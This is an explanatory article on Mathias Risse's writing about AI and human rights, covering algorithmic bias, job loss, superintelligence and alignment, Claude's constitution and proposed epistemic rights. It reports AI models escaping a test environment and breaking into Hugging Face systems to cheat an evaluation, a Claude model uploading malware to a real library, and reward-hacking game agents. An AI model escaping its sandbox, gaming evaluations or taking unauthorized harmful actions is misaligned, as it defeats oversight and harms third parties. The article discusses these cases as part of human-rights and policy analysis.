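# Mathias Risse on human rights and artificial intelligence

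## Who is Mathias Risse, and what harms from AI did he warn of in 2018?

Mathias Risse is a political philosopher at Harvard Kennedy School, a public policy school, where he directs the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. He mainly studies global justice, or what people and states owe one another across borders in matters such as trade, immigration and climate change. He also works on the philosophy of technology, and two of his works deal at length with artificial intelligence (AI). In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, Risse (2018) surveyed the harms that AI already does to human rights and those it might do later, up to the arrival of machines that surpass humans. His 2023 book, *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, offers a broader political theory for a society that depends on data.

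Risse grew up in Westphalia, Germany, received his doctorate from Princeton in 2000 and taught philosophy at Yale before moving to Harvard in 2002, according to *Mathias Risse*, a short biography from the Safra Center for Ethics. By July 2018 he was faculty director of Harvard Kennedy School's human rights center, after serving as its interim director. The center was then called the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, after Greg Carr, an alumnus who provided an initial endowment of $18 million for its founding in 1999. It became the Carr-Ryan Center on April 11, 2025, when the school announced a $10 million gift from the venture capitalist Vincent Ryan. Spenner and Vidhun reported in *HKS Human Rights Hub Renamed Carr-Ryan Center After $10 Million Donation* that the gift would cover the center's basic running costs rather than any particular program.

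Risse measures AI against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), the list of rights owed to every human being that the UN General Assembly adopted on December 10, 1948. In his reading, its central idea is that human life is inviolable, and that idea rests on an unspoken assumption that humans rank above other forms of life. A superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human, would put this assumption in doubt. So would a machine with moral status, meaning one whose interests count morally for its own sake. Long before either machine exists, engineers face the problem of value alignment, which is how to make an AI system's goals and behavior fit human values.

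### One paper, two abstracts

The paper first appeared in May 2018 as a Kennedy School working paper. *Revista Publicum*, a Brazilian journal, published it the same year, and *Human Rights Quarterly* published it in February 2019. Risse wrote it with the seventieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in mind, which fell in December 2018, and he closes with a forecast for the declaration's next seventy years.

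Risse begins the abstract of the 2018 working paper by anticipating machines that are sentient and intellectually superior to humans, and perhaps in time morally superior too. He calls it urgent to put them on the agenda, even though they may never arrive. One sentence near the end adds that technology already threatens other areas of human rights. Risse (2019) reversed this order in the journal version, *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*. The new abstract opens with discriminatory algorithms, then turns to changes in work that might put many people's place in society in question, a topic missing from the 2018 abstract. Superior machines come near the end, in a part he calls "highly speculative." The body of the 2018 paper has the same emphasis as its abstract. Three of its five sections deal mainly with minds, moral status and superintelligence before Risse turns to present-day harms.

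Both abstracts divide the harms of AI into short, medium and long term. The short-term harms already exist. The medium-term danger is that AI widens inequality until many people have no role in the economy, which Risse thinks is likely within the next seventy years of the UDHR, or by about 2088. The long-term prospect is superintelligence, which might be decades or centuries away and might never come. Risse orders the harms by when they would arrive, not by importance, and does not use this order to argue that any of them can wait.

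### Harm to rights that people already exercise

Risse writes that technology affects the exercise of every right in the UDHR. The declaration has thirty articles and he gives examples for about half a dozen rights, so he is generalizing from those cases.

Risse begins with protection against discrimination. Algorithms help to decide whom an insurer covers, what care a patient gets and which prisoners are released on parole. Many of them use machine learning, which finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions. If racism or sexism shaped those records, the algorithm reproduces the pattern even if nobody intends it to. Risse calls this "automating the status quo." He grants that algorithms are more consistent than people, since they return the same answer when given the same problem twice. But this also means that a biased rule applies without exception to everyone it covers.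 Risse also asserts that algorithms do better than humans wherever anyone has tested them, but the first reference he gives is a talk by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which is weak support for such a broad claim. Even if algorithms are more accurate, their remaining errors may fall unevenly on different groups.

Risse also warned of harm to freedom of expression. Fabricated video can show almost anybody doing anything, including acts of terrorism that never took place or that other people committed. He extends the worry to the liberty to make up one's own mind, which matters because forged video harms viewers, who lose the means to tell what happened, even though it silences nobody.

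Political participation increasingly depends on the internet, which makes it vulnerable to anyone who can disrupt the internet. Risse lists bots that take part in online debates, attacks on the devices that count votes, and attacks on public offices or utilities to create disorder. He uses the term "artificial stupidity" for the work of adversaries who try to turn the gains from AI into their opposite, so that a medium for debate among citizens becomes a means of deceiving them. His example is Russian manipulation of elections. The phrase is older than his paper and a little misleading here, because it suggests machines that make foolish mistakes. Developers can reduce bias by correcting data and design, but defense against artificial stupidity never ends because adversaries adapt to each correction.

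Risse cites a system that predicted verdicts in hundreds of cases at the European Court of Human Rights with 79 percent accuracy. He expects that as accuracy rises, it will become tempting to let such systems decide cases as well as forecast them. AI could also bring real benefits, and Amnesty International, the human rights organization, was exploring its use to provide legal advice to poor people, especially in India. But a machine-learning system may draw on so much data, so fast, that no one can reconstruct how it reached a result or examine the advice it gives. Risse calls the situations that could follow Kafkaesque. Better accuracy would not remove this problem, because a party who loses a case needs reasons to challenge on appeal, and a correct forecast of the judges' decision doesn't provide them.

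On privacy and security, Risse notes that drones and robot soldiers threaten people physically, but he spends more time on the electronic records that people leave behind in nearly everything they do. He imagines sensors that check on people in the shower and detect illness long before it becomes a problem. He concedes that this might well be in a person's interest, but the data could belong to a firm instead of the person they describe. He returns to this problem of ownership in the 2023 book. He judges the leading AI companies more powerful than oil companies ever were. In April 2018, a month before the paper appeared, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg testified to US senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Risse saw from the hearing how little senior lawmakers understood about the business of internet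 companies. Governments also rely on private experts for their own cyber security, so they will find it hard to enforce rights against the firms they depend on.

### People whom nobody needs

Risse bases his medium-term argument on economic history. He draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that capitalism in peacetime, left alone, increases inequality because those who own the economy gain more from it than those who only work in it. AI adds to this by raising the pay of people who produce technology or know how to magnify their impact with it. Risse also draws on the historian Walter Scheidel's claim that large reductions in inequality have come only after calamities such as war, epidemics or social breakdown.

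Landowners needed tenants to pay them rent, and factory owners needed workers to run the machines and customers to buy the products. The rich therefore depended on everyone else, however badly they treated them. Owners of AI, Risse argues, may not need the rest of the population as workers or customers. People on the losing side of the technological divide would then be redundant as market participants, and he infers that this might "undermine the point of their membership in political community." In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School for the UDHR's anniversary, he said that people shut out of the workplace also become less and less relevant to the political process. He pictures company-owned enclaves that have excellent social services and shut everyone else out, while the population around them receives just enough to keep it from rebelling.

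While automation is partial, owners have some reason to keep human workers, because people without wages cannot buy much of what firms sell. This does not protect any particular worker. Each firm saves money by cutting its own wage bill and relies on other firms' employees to buy its products, so all firms may cut wages even though all of them lose customers. Owners also need these customers less as automation advances, because they want revenue in order to buy things that other people make. If their machines can supply them with food, housing, medicine and security, or if they can trade within a small circle of other owners, they can do without a mass market. Risse's conclusion therefore depends on a strong premise, that machines can replace nearly all the human labor that owners want, and on ownership staying in few hands.

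It is less clear that people who lose their economic value also lose their political value. Children and pensioners do little paid work, and no one concludes that their citizenship is pointless. People without jobs keep their votes in a democracy, and the UDHR grants rights to everyone regardless of usefulness. But people whose labor nobody wants do lose power, because they can no longer strike to enforce the rights they hold on paper.

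On this reading, Risse's argument is a political forecast. He agrees that the world would be rich enough to offer everyone a decent life, but doubts that the privileged would be willing to do so if they no longer feared violent disruption. Taxes and cash payments would restore people's incomes and allow them to be customers again, but recipients would have to keep winning the political fight over the payments. Wider ownership of the machines would make their incomes more secure.

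This is why Risse ends by criticizing his own side. He writes that over seventy years the human rights movement has often failed to stress distributive justice, the question of how a society should share out wealth, opportunities and burdens. He cites Karl Marx's essay *On the Jewish Question* for the idea that a society built around rights alone misses too much. Human rights mostly set a minimum for each individual, and AI could split a society in two even if the people outside the enclaves still had a modest version of that minimum. To object to the split, we have to compare shares and ask what the members of a society owe one another, and a list of individual entitlements gives little help with that.

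The criticism needs qualifying because the UDHR itself includes rights to work and to an adequate standard of living, so mass exclusion from employment would already count as a violation. Risse also offers little evidence about what the movement did or did not campaign for. Risse (2019) nonetheless held to the conclusion in *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, again calling for a greater focus on domestic and global distributive justice so that societies do not fall apart.

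### The forecast on jobs and the labor market of 2026

Risse warned that AI could eliminate jobs, but he did not treat this as certain. He noted that every earlier wave of technology had created more jobs than it destroyed, and that AI might do the same. He called it naive to count on this, since making people competitive would take a radical overhaul of education, and he was more hopeful for Europe than for the United States. He also cited studies that found up to 50 percent of jobs susceptible to automation, which is an estimate of what machines could do rather than what employers will choose to automate.

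Eight years later, there is some evidence to compare with Risse's warnings. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall arose because employers hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring boom.

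The number is uncertain in other ways too. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, instead extended the trend of 2015 to 2019, when the white-collar sectors he tracks grew by 1.9 percent a year, and arrived at a gap of roughly 3 million. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Such a group has a stake in the view that AI disrupts work and that training can repair the damage.

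The signal is sharper for young graduates. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, initial employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they shifted to lower-paying sectors. This fits Risse's forecast badly in one respect. In the anniversary interview he expected exclusion to strike people who lack education and training, and these people have degrees. (He did mention law, accountancy and medicine in the paper as professions that were no longer safe.)

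The closest match to Risse's fear is in the core white-collar sectors, where output kept growing over three years while employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). These sectors account for more than 40 percent of US GDP and 20 percent of employment. But their employment peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is too early for chatbots to have started the decline, and it had fallen by only 1.9 percent by February 2026. The jobs under the greatest threat make up a small share of all employment, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). Mass redundancy has not happened so far, but the forecast runs to 2088.

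Others share Risse's view on education. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But some 11 million workers may have to change occupations, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

Irwin and Brown also describe a proposal that addresses Risse's argument more directly than retraining does. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants government to prioritize full employment over cash payments and to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that tight job markets give workers options and let them demand better wages. Cash payments would replace lost income, but Sperling's plan would also keep people in demand,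 which Risse fears they will no longer be.

### Present harms against future ones

Risse discussed both biased parole decisions and superintelligence in one paper. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, written in September 2026 after public warnings from the leaders of AI companies, Domino and Weedon (2026) object that imagined catastrophes dominate the discussion and draw attention away from what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They also criticize how companies and researchers use the word "risk" to mean a property of a model that engineers can measure and reduce with safeguards. They argue that this usage gives responsibility to the laboratories that build and test the models, while accountability to the people affected gets less attention.

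One of Domino and Weedon's cases dates from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to collect data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Journalists described a rogue agent. Domino and Weedon point to the people who designed and configured the test, and to an OpenAI team that had noticed an agent from the experiment on the internet in May.

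Domino and Weedon give examples to support the claim that discussion of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, but a message test gives reason to doubt that this holds for the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which covers 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the highest potential to mobilize people, while existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) came last in every demographic group. The test measured only how people respond to messages, so journalists and officials may still neglect present harms while they discuss extinction.

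Much of the complaint matches what Risse says about the power of companies, but he wants the distant questions discussed now. In the anniversary interview, he said nobody should ask them for the first time when such machines are already here. In the paper he adds that value alignment becomes a problem well before superintelligence does, and that the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what states and companies must do to prevent and remedy harm to human rights, already apply to AI. Those principles require a company to ask which groups are most vulnerable and how to ensure access to remedy, the questions Domino and Weedon find missing from the debate. Risse also thinks engineers are sure to help shape the future, but that human rights advocates could easily be left out if they ignore the subject.

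The Hugging Face break-in supports Risse here. He places machines that escape human control in the long term, one of his three horizons, but this breach happened in 2026. It also raised the same questions about design and responsibility that a human rights lawyer would ask about a biased parole algorithm.

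## Would a superintelligence respect human rights?

Human rights give each person protection that people are unwilling to give other species. Risse thinks philosophers can justify this, but that it does not entitle us to do whatever we like to animals or the environment. So far no other creature has been able to contest the arrangement. He writes that the best animals could hope for was a place in human society as pets, livestock or zoo displays. We control animals because we can create surroundings in which they are subordinate, but we might be unable to do the same with machines smarter than us.

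A superintelligence might have the power to ignore human rights, and it might also weaken the reason for having them. If humans deserve more protection than cows because humans are more intelligent, then a superintelligence deserves more protection than humans. Article 1 of the UDHR describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience," and a superintelligence would have more reason than any of us. In the anniversary interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Risse said the declaration's main purpose is to protect humans, but it also treats them as different from everything else.

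The worry about reasons is less serious than the worry about power. Rights usually depend on passing a threshold, not on rank. A brilliant physicist has no more human rights than someone who failed school mathematics, so a smarter machine could pass the threshold without pushing anyone else below it. But this doesn't settle whether a being that could violate human rights with impunity would choose not to. Risse looks for an answer in the philosophers David Hume, Immanuel Kant, Thomas Hobbes and T. M. Scanlon.

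### Hume and Kant on reason and values

Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that reason helps us get what we want but does not determine what we value. Risse assumes that reason, rationality and intelligence are similar enough to treat as one thing here, so on Hume's view a superintelligence could have any goal and any attitude toward humans. The usual example is a machine that wants to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe. It could harm people without hating them, because they are made of material that it could turn into paperclips.

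Risse asks how we would know that such a goal was misguided, given that the machine would be so much smarter than us. This is less of a problem on Hume's view, because if reason doesn't fix goals, greater intelligence gives the machine's goals no authority over ours. And although a superintelligence could value anything on this view, people will build it and try to choose its goals, so it may still end up valuing what they intended.

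Kant, Hume's younger German contemporary, derived morality from rationality itself. His Categorical Imperative forbids rational beings to use anyone's rational capacities, including their own, purely as a means. This rules out gratuitous violence and deception. In another version, it forbids actions that could not survive if everybody did them: if everyone stole there would be no property, and if everyone felt free to lie there would be no communication. Risse's sketch of the argument, applied to a machine, has five steps:

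1. The machine values something, whatever it may be.
2. Things have value only because rational beings choose them.
3. By valuing anything, the machine is therefore committed to valuing its own capacity to value.
4. Humans have relevantly the same capacity.
5. If the machine tramples on humans in pursuit of its own ends, it attacks something that it is committed to valuing, and so contradicts itself.

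If this argument works, we would have nothing to fear from a superintelligence, and it might even be a model of ethical behavior. Risse points out that human moral judgment is parochial because it evolved in small groups, and that AI might do better in a world where people's actions affect strangers on other continents. He doesn't rely on the argument, because many able philosophers have rejected it.

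A paperclip maximizer could refuse the second step. It could treat paperclips as the only thing worth having, whether or not it chose them, and its own power of choice as a tool for making more of them. It would then not be committed to valuing that power in itself or in anyone else. It could also refuse the fourth step and regard human choice as too crude to count as the same capacity, much as many people regard the choices of a chimpanzee. Even if every step holds, the argument protects only rational beings, so a Kantian would need a further argument to cover newborn babies and people with severe dementia, whom the UDHR also protects.

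### Understanding morality without caring about it

There is also a gap between seeing that an action is wrong and having a motive to avoid it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung uses this gap to defend philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Dung does not discuss Kant, but the defense also applies to Kant's argument.

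One objection to the thesis is that moral ability may be part of intelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to adopt a moral goal, because doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips. It could follow all five of Kant's steps and agree with the conclusion without changing what it does.

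People change their final goals after reflection, which suggests that a machine might too. Dung replies that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to accept, because hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of another goal. Dung also replies, more convincingly, that humans and AI systems are very different, and that training may set a machine's goals independently of its reasoning.

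Another objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are. Suppose that objective moral truths exist, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. Then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward objective moral truths, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward the link between judgment and motivation. But Dung argues that the link only settles which judgments count as sincere. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a defender of the link would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgment, even though this would not have prevented the killing.

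A Kantian can answer that an agent who sees a contradiction in its own will and persists in it is not fully rational. This is a fair reply, but it relies on a different concept from Dung's. Dung uses "intelligence" for the ability to attain goals, whatever they are, while Kant's "rationality" includes consistency in what one wills. Kant and Dung could both be right, since a machine might be capable enough to threaten human rights without being rational in Kant's sense. Kant's argument would reassure us only if any highly capable machine had to be rational in that sense.

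Dung has some evidence that people can. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system with rewards, and they can get it to pursue almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems became very good at moving in circles forever because this earned more points than playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence, and whether other kinds of training are as flexible.

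The game-playing systems fit Hume's view, because they combined great skill with a pointless goal. But a Kantian need not accept them as a test of Kant's argument, which is about beings that value things and choose for reasons. Nobody has shown that these systems do. Kant also accepted that people often act against their duty, because they have inclinations as well as reason. This weakens the Kantian case for expecting a superintelligence to respect human rights, since a goal left over from training could lead a machine to act against its duty, as inclinations lead people to.

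### Hobbes and Scanlon on living alongside humans

Hobbes, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought peace was possible without shared values. He imagined people who want to survive but have no common authority over them, a condition he called the state of nature. Even if each is willing to cooperate, none can be sure that the others are, and because so much is at stake, each has a reason to strike first. They escape this condition by accepting a shared authority. Risse suggests that several superintelligences might reason about one another in the same way.

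A Hobbesian agreement among superintelligences cannot work if there is only one, or if all of them are closely linked. It also gives humans no say. In Hobbes's account, people have a reason to make peace with everyone because even the weakest can kill the strongest, and we might pose no such threat to a superintelligence. Two countries can settle a border without consulting the wildlife that lives on it. Risse says only that it is unclear whether humans would benefit. We would probably do better while the machines still depended on something we control, such as power stations. The same idea, that people are safer when somebody needs them, underlies his forecast about the labor market.

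Scanlon, a contemporary American philosopher, connects morality with responding appropriately to what has value. A superintelligence might be moral in this sense. It would then treat us with respect because of the human brain's astounding abilities, and might give us some protection. But Risse notes that animals have remarkable abilities too, and humans have mostly used them as instruments. He hopes a superintelligence would do better than we have, and concludes that we cannot know this but need not be pessimistic.

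That hope assumes that a more intelligent being responds better to value, which Hume denies. Respect for human abilities also falls well short of respect for human rights. Conservationists who admire a rare species may be content to keep a healthy population alive, whereas human rights belong to each individual, including people with no remarkable abilities.

Risse returned to these arguments a year later with the political scientist Steven Livingston. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Risse and Livingston (2019) ask what machines would owe humans and what humans would owe superintelligent machines, while granting that people dispute whether superintelligence is feasible. They draw on the 2018 paper for the duties of machines and credit the point about Hobbes to a 2017 talk by Railton. What humans would owe machines depends partly on what a mind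 is, and Risse and Livingston cite philosophers who disagree about this, among them David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett.

These duties do not have to be mutual. We owe a great deal to babies, who owe us nothing. Risse notes that corporations can own property, commit crimes and be tried for them despite having no consciousness, and that the law could treat AI systems similarly. A machine could then have enforceable duties to people even if nobody owed it moral concern. If machines did turn out to merit protection, he thinks the UDHR might have to apply to some of them.

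### Human rights as the standard for alignment

None of the four philosophers gives us much assurance, so Risse wants work on value alignment to start now, with human rights as the values. He traces the problem back to Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), which sets out three laws for robots. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Risse reports that people have long considered these laws not specific enough. For example, they do not settle whether the health sensors Risse imagined in the shower would do harm or prevent it, while the UDHR at least lists privacy as something to protect.

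Risse picks out the Asilomar Principles from among the attempts to replace Asimov's laws. The Future of Life Institute, founded around physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, produced them at a 2017 conference in California. Thirteen of the 23 principles come under the heading of ethics and values. According to these, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and human auditors should be able to check the reasoning of any system that takes part in a judicial decision. Under Principle 10, designers should ensure that highly autonomous systems act in line with human values throughout their operation. Principle 11 lists those values as "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity."

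Risse was pleased to find rights on the list, but he complained that none of these efforts was connected to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights or to the human rights movement. The Guiding Principles would add a procedure, but they cover how a company should behave, not what its machine should value. Risse treats these as the same thing, but a company could carry out every assessment properly and still train a model whose goals it had misunderstood.

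The UDHR is also hard to use as a set of instructions. It lists rights without ranking them, so it offers no answer when a chatbot must choose between one person's free expression and another's protection from discrimination. Courts settle such conflicts case by case, and an AI system would need something like their judgment as well as the list.

Some AI researchers see it as ethical imperialism to build human rights into machines that people everywhere will use, and would prefer AI to absorb input from around the world, as in crowdsourcing. Risse concedes that his approach assumes that universal values exist in the form of rights and that we roughly know which rights there are. He defends it by saying that human rights have substantial global support and that people in many countries have already translated them into local terms.

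Crowdsourcing also requires philosophical commitments. Somebody has to decide whom to ask and how to count the answers, and a majority may well favor discrimination against a minority. The two methods can also lead to similar results. When Anthropic (2023) drew up principles from public input, one was that the model should prefer answers that respect human rights, including equality and freedom from discrimination. A critic could reply that this only shows how widely the vocabulary of human rights has spread.

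Risse expected China to be a harder obstacle to overcome. He was sure it would be a leading producer of AI and would have "little inclination" to align AI with human rights. He did not think this should stop others from trying, and he speculated that AI systems might in time exchange thoughts on how best to align with humans. It would help if everyone adopted the same solution, but he had little hope of that.

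### What companies and governments did next

In 2023 Anthropic did something close to what Risse had proposed. It published a "constitution" for its AI model Claude, a list of principles from several sources. According to Fortune (2026), the sources included the UDHR and Apple's terms of service. One principle, quoted in an article on techyes, was to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of ..." which closely follows Article 1 of the UDHR. In training, a model compared possible answers and picked the one that best fitted a principle, and Anthropic used these choices to steer Claude toward similar answers.

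Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told VentureBeat at the time that the company expected to keep revising the document. The January 2026 version is very different. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and a narrow rule can give a model the wrong idea of what kind of agent it is. They list considerations for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm. Several of these, including privacy, political freedom and equal treatment, correspond to rights in the UDHR, though others, such as animal welfare and the benefits of innovation, do not. In late November 2026, *Claude's Constitution* still described itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude.

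Claude's constitution differs from a list of rights. Other people's convenience cannot easily outweigh a right, but the constitution treats privacy as one consideration among many. Human rights law also allows governments to limit privacy and free expression for good reasons, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. But human rights law forbids torture absolutely, and the constitution reserves that kind of prohibition for seven "hard constraints." Most of these concern catastrophes, such as weapons capable of mass casualties or an illegitimate seizure of extreme power. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to put human oversight above its broader ethical principles for now, in case training has given it bad values that nobody has noticed. If Hume is right, this is a sensible precaution, because a machine's confidence in its values would not be evidence that they are good.

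Writing values down does not guarantee that a model will follow them. In *One effort to safeguard humanity*, Larkin (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that he would not expect Claude to follow its constitution 100 percent of the time. In one case, a Claude model called Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, where someone caught it within an hour. Better values might not have prevented this, because the model was mistaken about where it was.

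Governments have meanwhile written human rights into their own statements on AI. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution, backed by more than 120 other countries, calling for respect for human rights in the design and use of AI, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The UN Human Rights Council went further on October 6, 2026, with Resolution 63/15. The legal scholar Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* that the council had passed resolutions on new digital technologies since 2019, but this is its first detailed one about AI alone.

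The resolution cites the UN Guiding Principles, which Risse had found missing from earlier efforts. It calls for companies and states to assess the effects of AI on human rights, and for meaningful human oversight and effective remedies. It says that human dignity and agency should remain central to how people design, use and govern AI. Shany welcomes the text but finds several shortcomings. Council resolutions do not bind states, and this one asks them to regulate AI in light of their national contexts, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The council adopted it without a vote, so its adoption is weak evidence of how far governments agree.

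China has been more willing to discuss AI and human rights than Risse expected. In July 2026 it delivered a joint statement to the council on behalf of 65 countries, according to *China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In September it co-hosted an event in Geneva where speakers described brain-computer interfaces for disabled people and AI in disaster relief, according to Xinhua's *China hosts event themed "AI empowering human rights development" in Geneva* (2026). But the July statement, as Xinhua summarizes it, makes four proposals about development, accessibility and fair shares of the benefits, and none mentions privacy, surveillance or free expression. These are the areas where a government is most likely to violate rights with AI, and Risse's doubt about China still stands there.

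## What new rights does Political Theory of the Digital Age propose?

Risse wants AI to respect the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but in *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023) he argues that people now need additional rights, mainly epistemic ones. These protect people as knowers and as people about whom things are known. When the UN adopted the declaration in 1948, no government or company could record nearly everything that people read, bought and asked.

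Risse (2023) starts *Political Theory of the Digital Age* by saying that neither political practices nor liberal philosophers have kept up with technology. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Eggert (2025) finds that the book's deeper concern is what political philosophy should aim for.

### What Rawls left out

Much of today's liberal philosophy builds on John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asked how free and equal citizens should arrange their main institutions. Rawls argued that citizens should share equally the goods they produce together, unless an unequal division benefits everyone. According to Dolgov's (2023) review, *Brave new digital world*, Risse thinks this tradition overlooks both the importance of technology and citizens' role in gathering and supplying information. Rawls's principle still covers income from AI as readily as income from factories. The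 philosopher Michael Schefczyk therefore goes too far when he says, in a comment quoted by Risse's publisher, that neglecting technology has condemned the tradition to irrelevance on one of the most pressing questions of our time. But a principle about fair shares is not enough to judge a technology that changes what citizens know and believe.

Risse keeps Rawls's idea of public reason, that citizens should justify fundamental political decisions to one another with reasons that people of different beliefs can accept. For example, someone who wants to ban face recognition in public squares could argue that it frightens people away from protests, which matters to believers and atheists alike, but could not rely on scripture alone.

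Risse also draws on Karl Marx's view that a society's economic structure depends on the state of its technology, and Herbert Marcuse's view that entertainment technology can make people comfortable with a lack of freedom. He discusses the Amish, who control technology closely because their survival as a community depends on doing so. He concludes that political philosophy must always be a philosophy of technology too.

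In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, an open version of the book's chapter on democracy, Risse borrows a distinction from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Atomic energy requires a technical and military elite to run and guard it, whoever is in government, while roads can connect everyone or cut poor districts off from jobs, depending on where planners put them. Risse thinks AI is like roads in that its political effects depend on choices people can still make.

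De Ruvo, reviewing the book in *Mathias Risse, Political Theory of the Digital Age*, doubts that these thinkers fit together. Rawls disagrees with Marx, Marcuse and Michel Foucault about the free market, so combining them may leave readers unsure what Risse recommends. This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Rawls thought justice required either widely shared property or democratic socialism. De Ruvo also thinks the economic governance of platforms is the subject Risse handles least well.

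Foucault held that power shapes what people accept as knowledge. If so, citizens might accept a bad justification because the companies that inform them have made it seem obvious, and public reasoning would not reveal the mistake. Risse's new rights would partly address this problem by giving citizens some control over the systems that inform them.

### Four roles in one search

Risse calls the setting for these rights a digital lifeworld, meaning everyday life among electronic devices, data and algorithms. The term "lifeworld" is familiar from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, and Risse credits the digital version to the writer Jamie Susskind in *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights* (2021).

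An "epistemic actor" is anyone who seeks or reveals information in an exchange. Risse prefers "actor" to "agent" because people mostly follow a script they did not write. Foucault's term for this script is *episteme*, meaning an era's rules about how to inquire, who may do so and what counts as knowledge. In *Knowing and Being Known*, Risse (2023) says each person has four roles in an episteme: individual knower, collective knower, individual known and collective known.

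Suppose a woman wakes up with a numb hand and searches for the symptom on her phone. As an individual knower, she wants to find out what is wrong, and she has to judge whether a page comes from a hospital or from someone selling pills. As part of a collective knower, she helps maintain the standards by which people look for medical knowledge. If she trusts the first result and sends it to her sister, she makes it slightly more normal to ask a search engine before a doctor.

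She is also an individual known. The company that runs the search engine can record her question and may infer that she is ill before she tells anyone. Finally, she belongs to a collective known, because her search joins millions of others. Analysts might find that people who search for numb hands at night often go on to develop a certain disease. The company could apply this pattern to people who have never searched for anything medical. If she deletes her search history, the pattern remains, because it does not depend on any one person.

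### What the UDHR covers and what Risse would add

The novelist H. G. Wells proposed a declaration of rights in 1940 that included a right to knowledge. The UDHR does not use the word "knowledge", but Risse finds that it protects people in three of the four roles.

| Role | Rights already in the UDHR | What Risse would add |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knower | Freedom of thought and opinion; education (Articles 18, 19 and 26) | Education about data and digital life; action by governments and companies against the systematic spread of falsehoods |
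| Collective knower | Cultural rights; a share in scientific progress (Articles 22 and 27) | A say in the design of the systems through which people gain knowledge |
| Individual known | Privacy, honor and reputation (Article 12) | Protection of personal data; protection against new threats such as deepfakes |
| Collective known | None | Broadly shared control over collected data |

He arrived at these additions by asking what the values of welfare, autonomy, dignity and self-government require in each role. The book also includes a right to be forgotten, suitably defined, which would let people have some information about themselves removed from public view.

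Since the late 1970s, scholars have sorted human rights into three generations: civil and political rights; economic, social and cultural rights; and rights that groups hold together. Risse wants the rights of digital life to count as a fourth, partly because digital lifeworlds arose after the first three generations and partly because people may one day need a right to exercise human intelligence among smarter machines.

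Risse considers control over collected data the most important addition. Article 21 of the UDHR already gives everyone the right to take part in government, and citizens can vote for laws about data, so the gap in the UDHR may be smaller than he suggests. But voting only helps people who can win a majority, while a human right would also bind a government that preferred to leave control with the companies.

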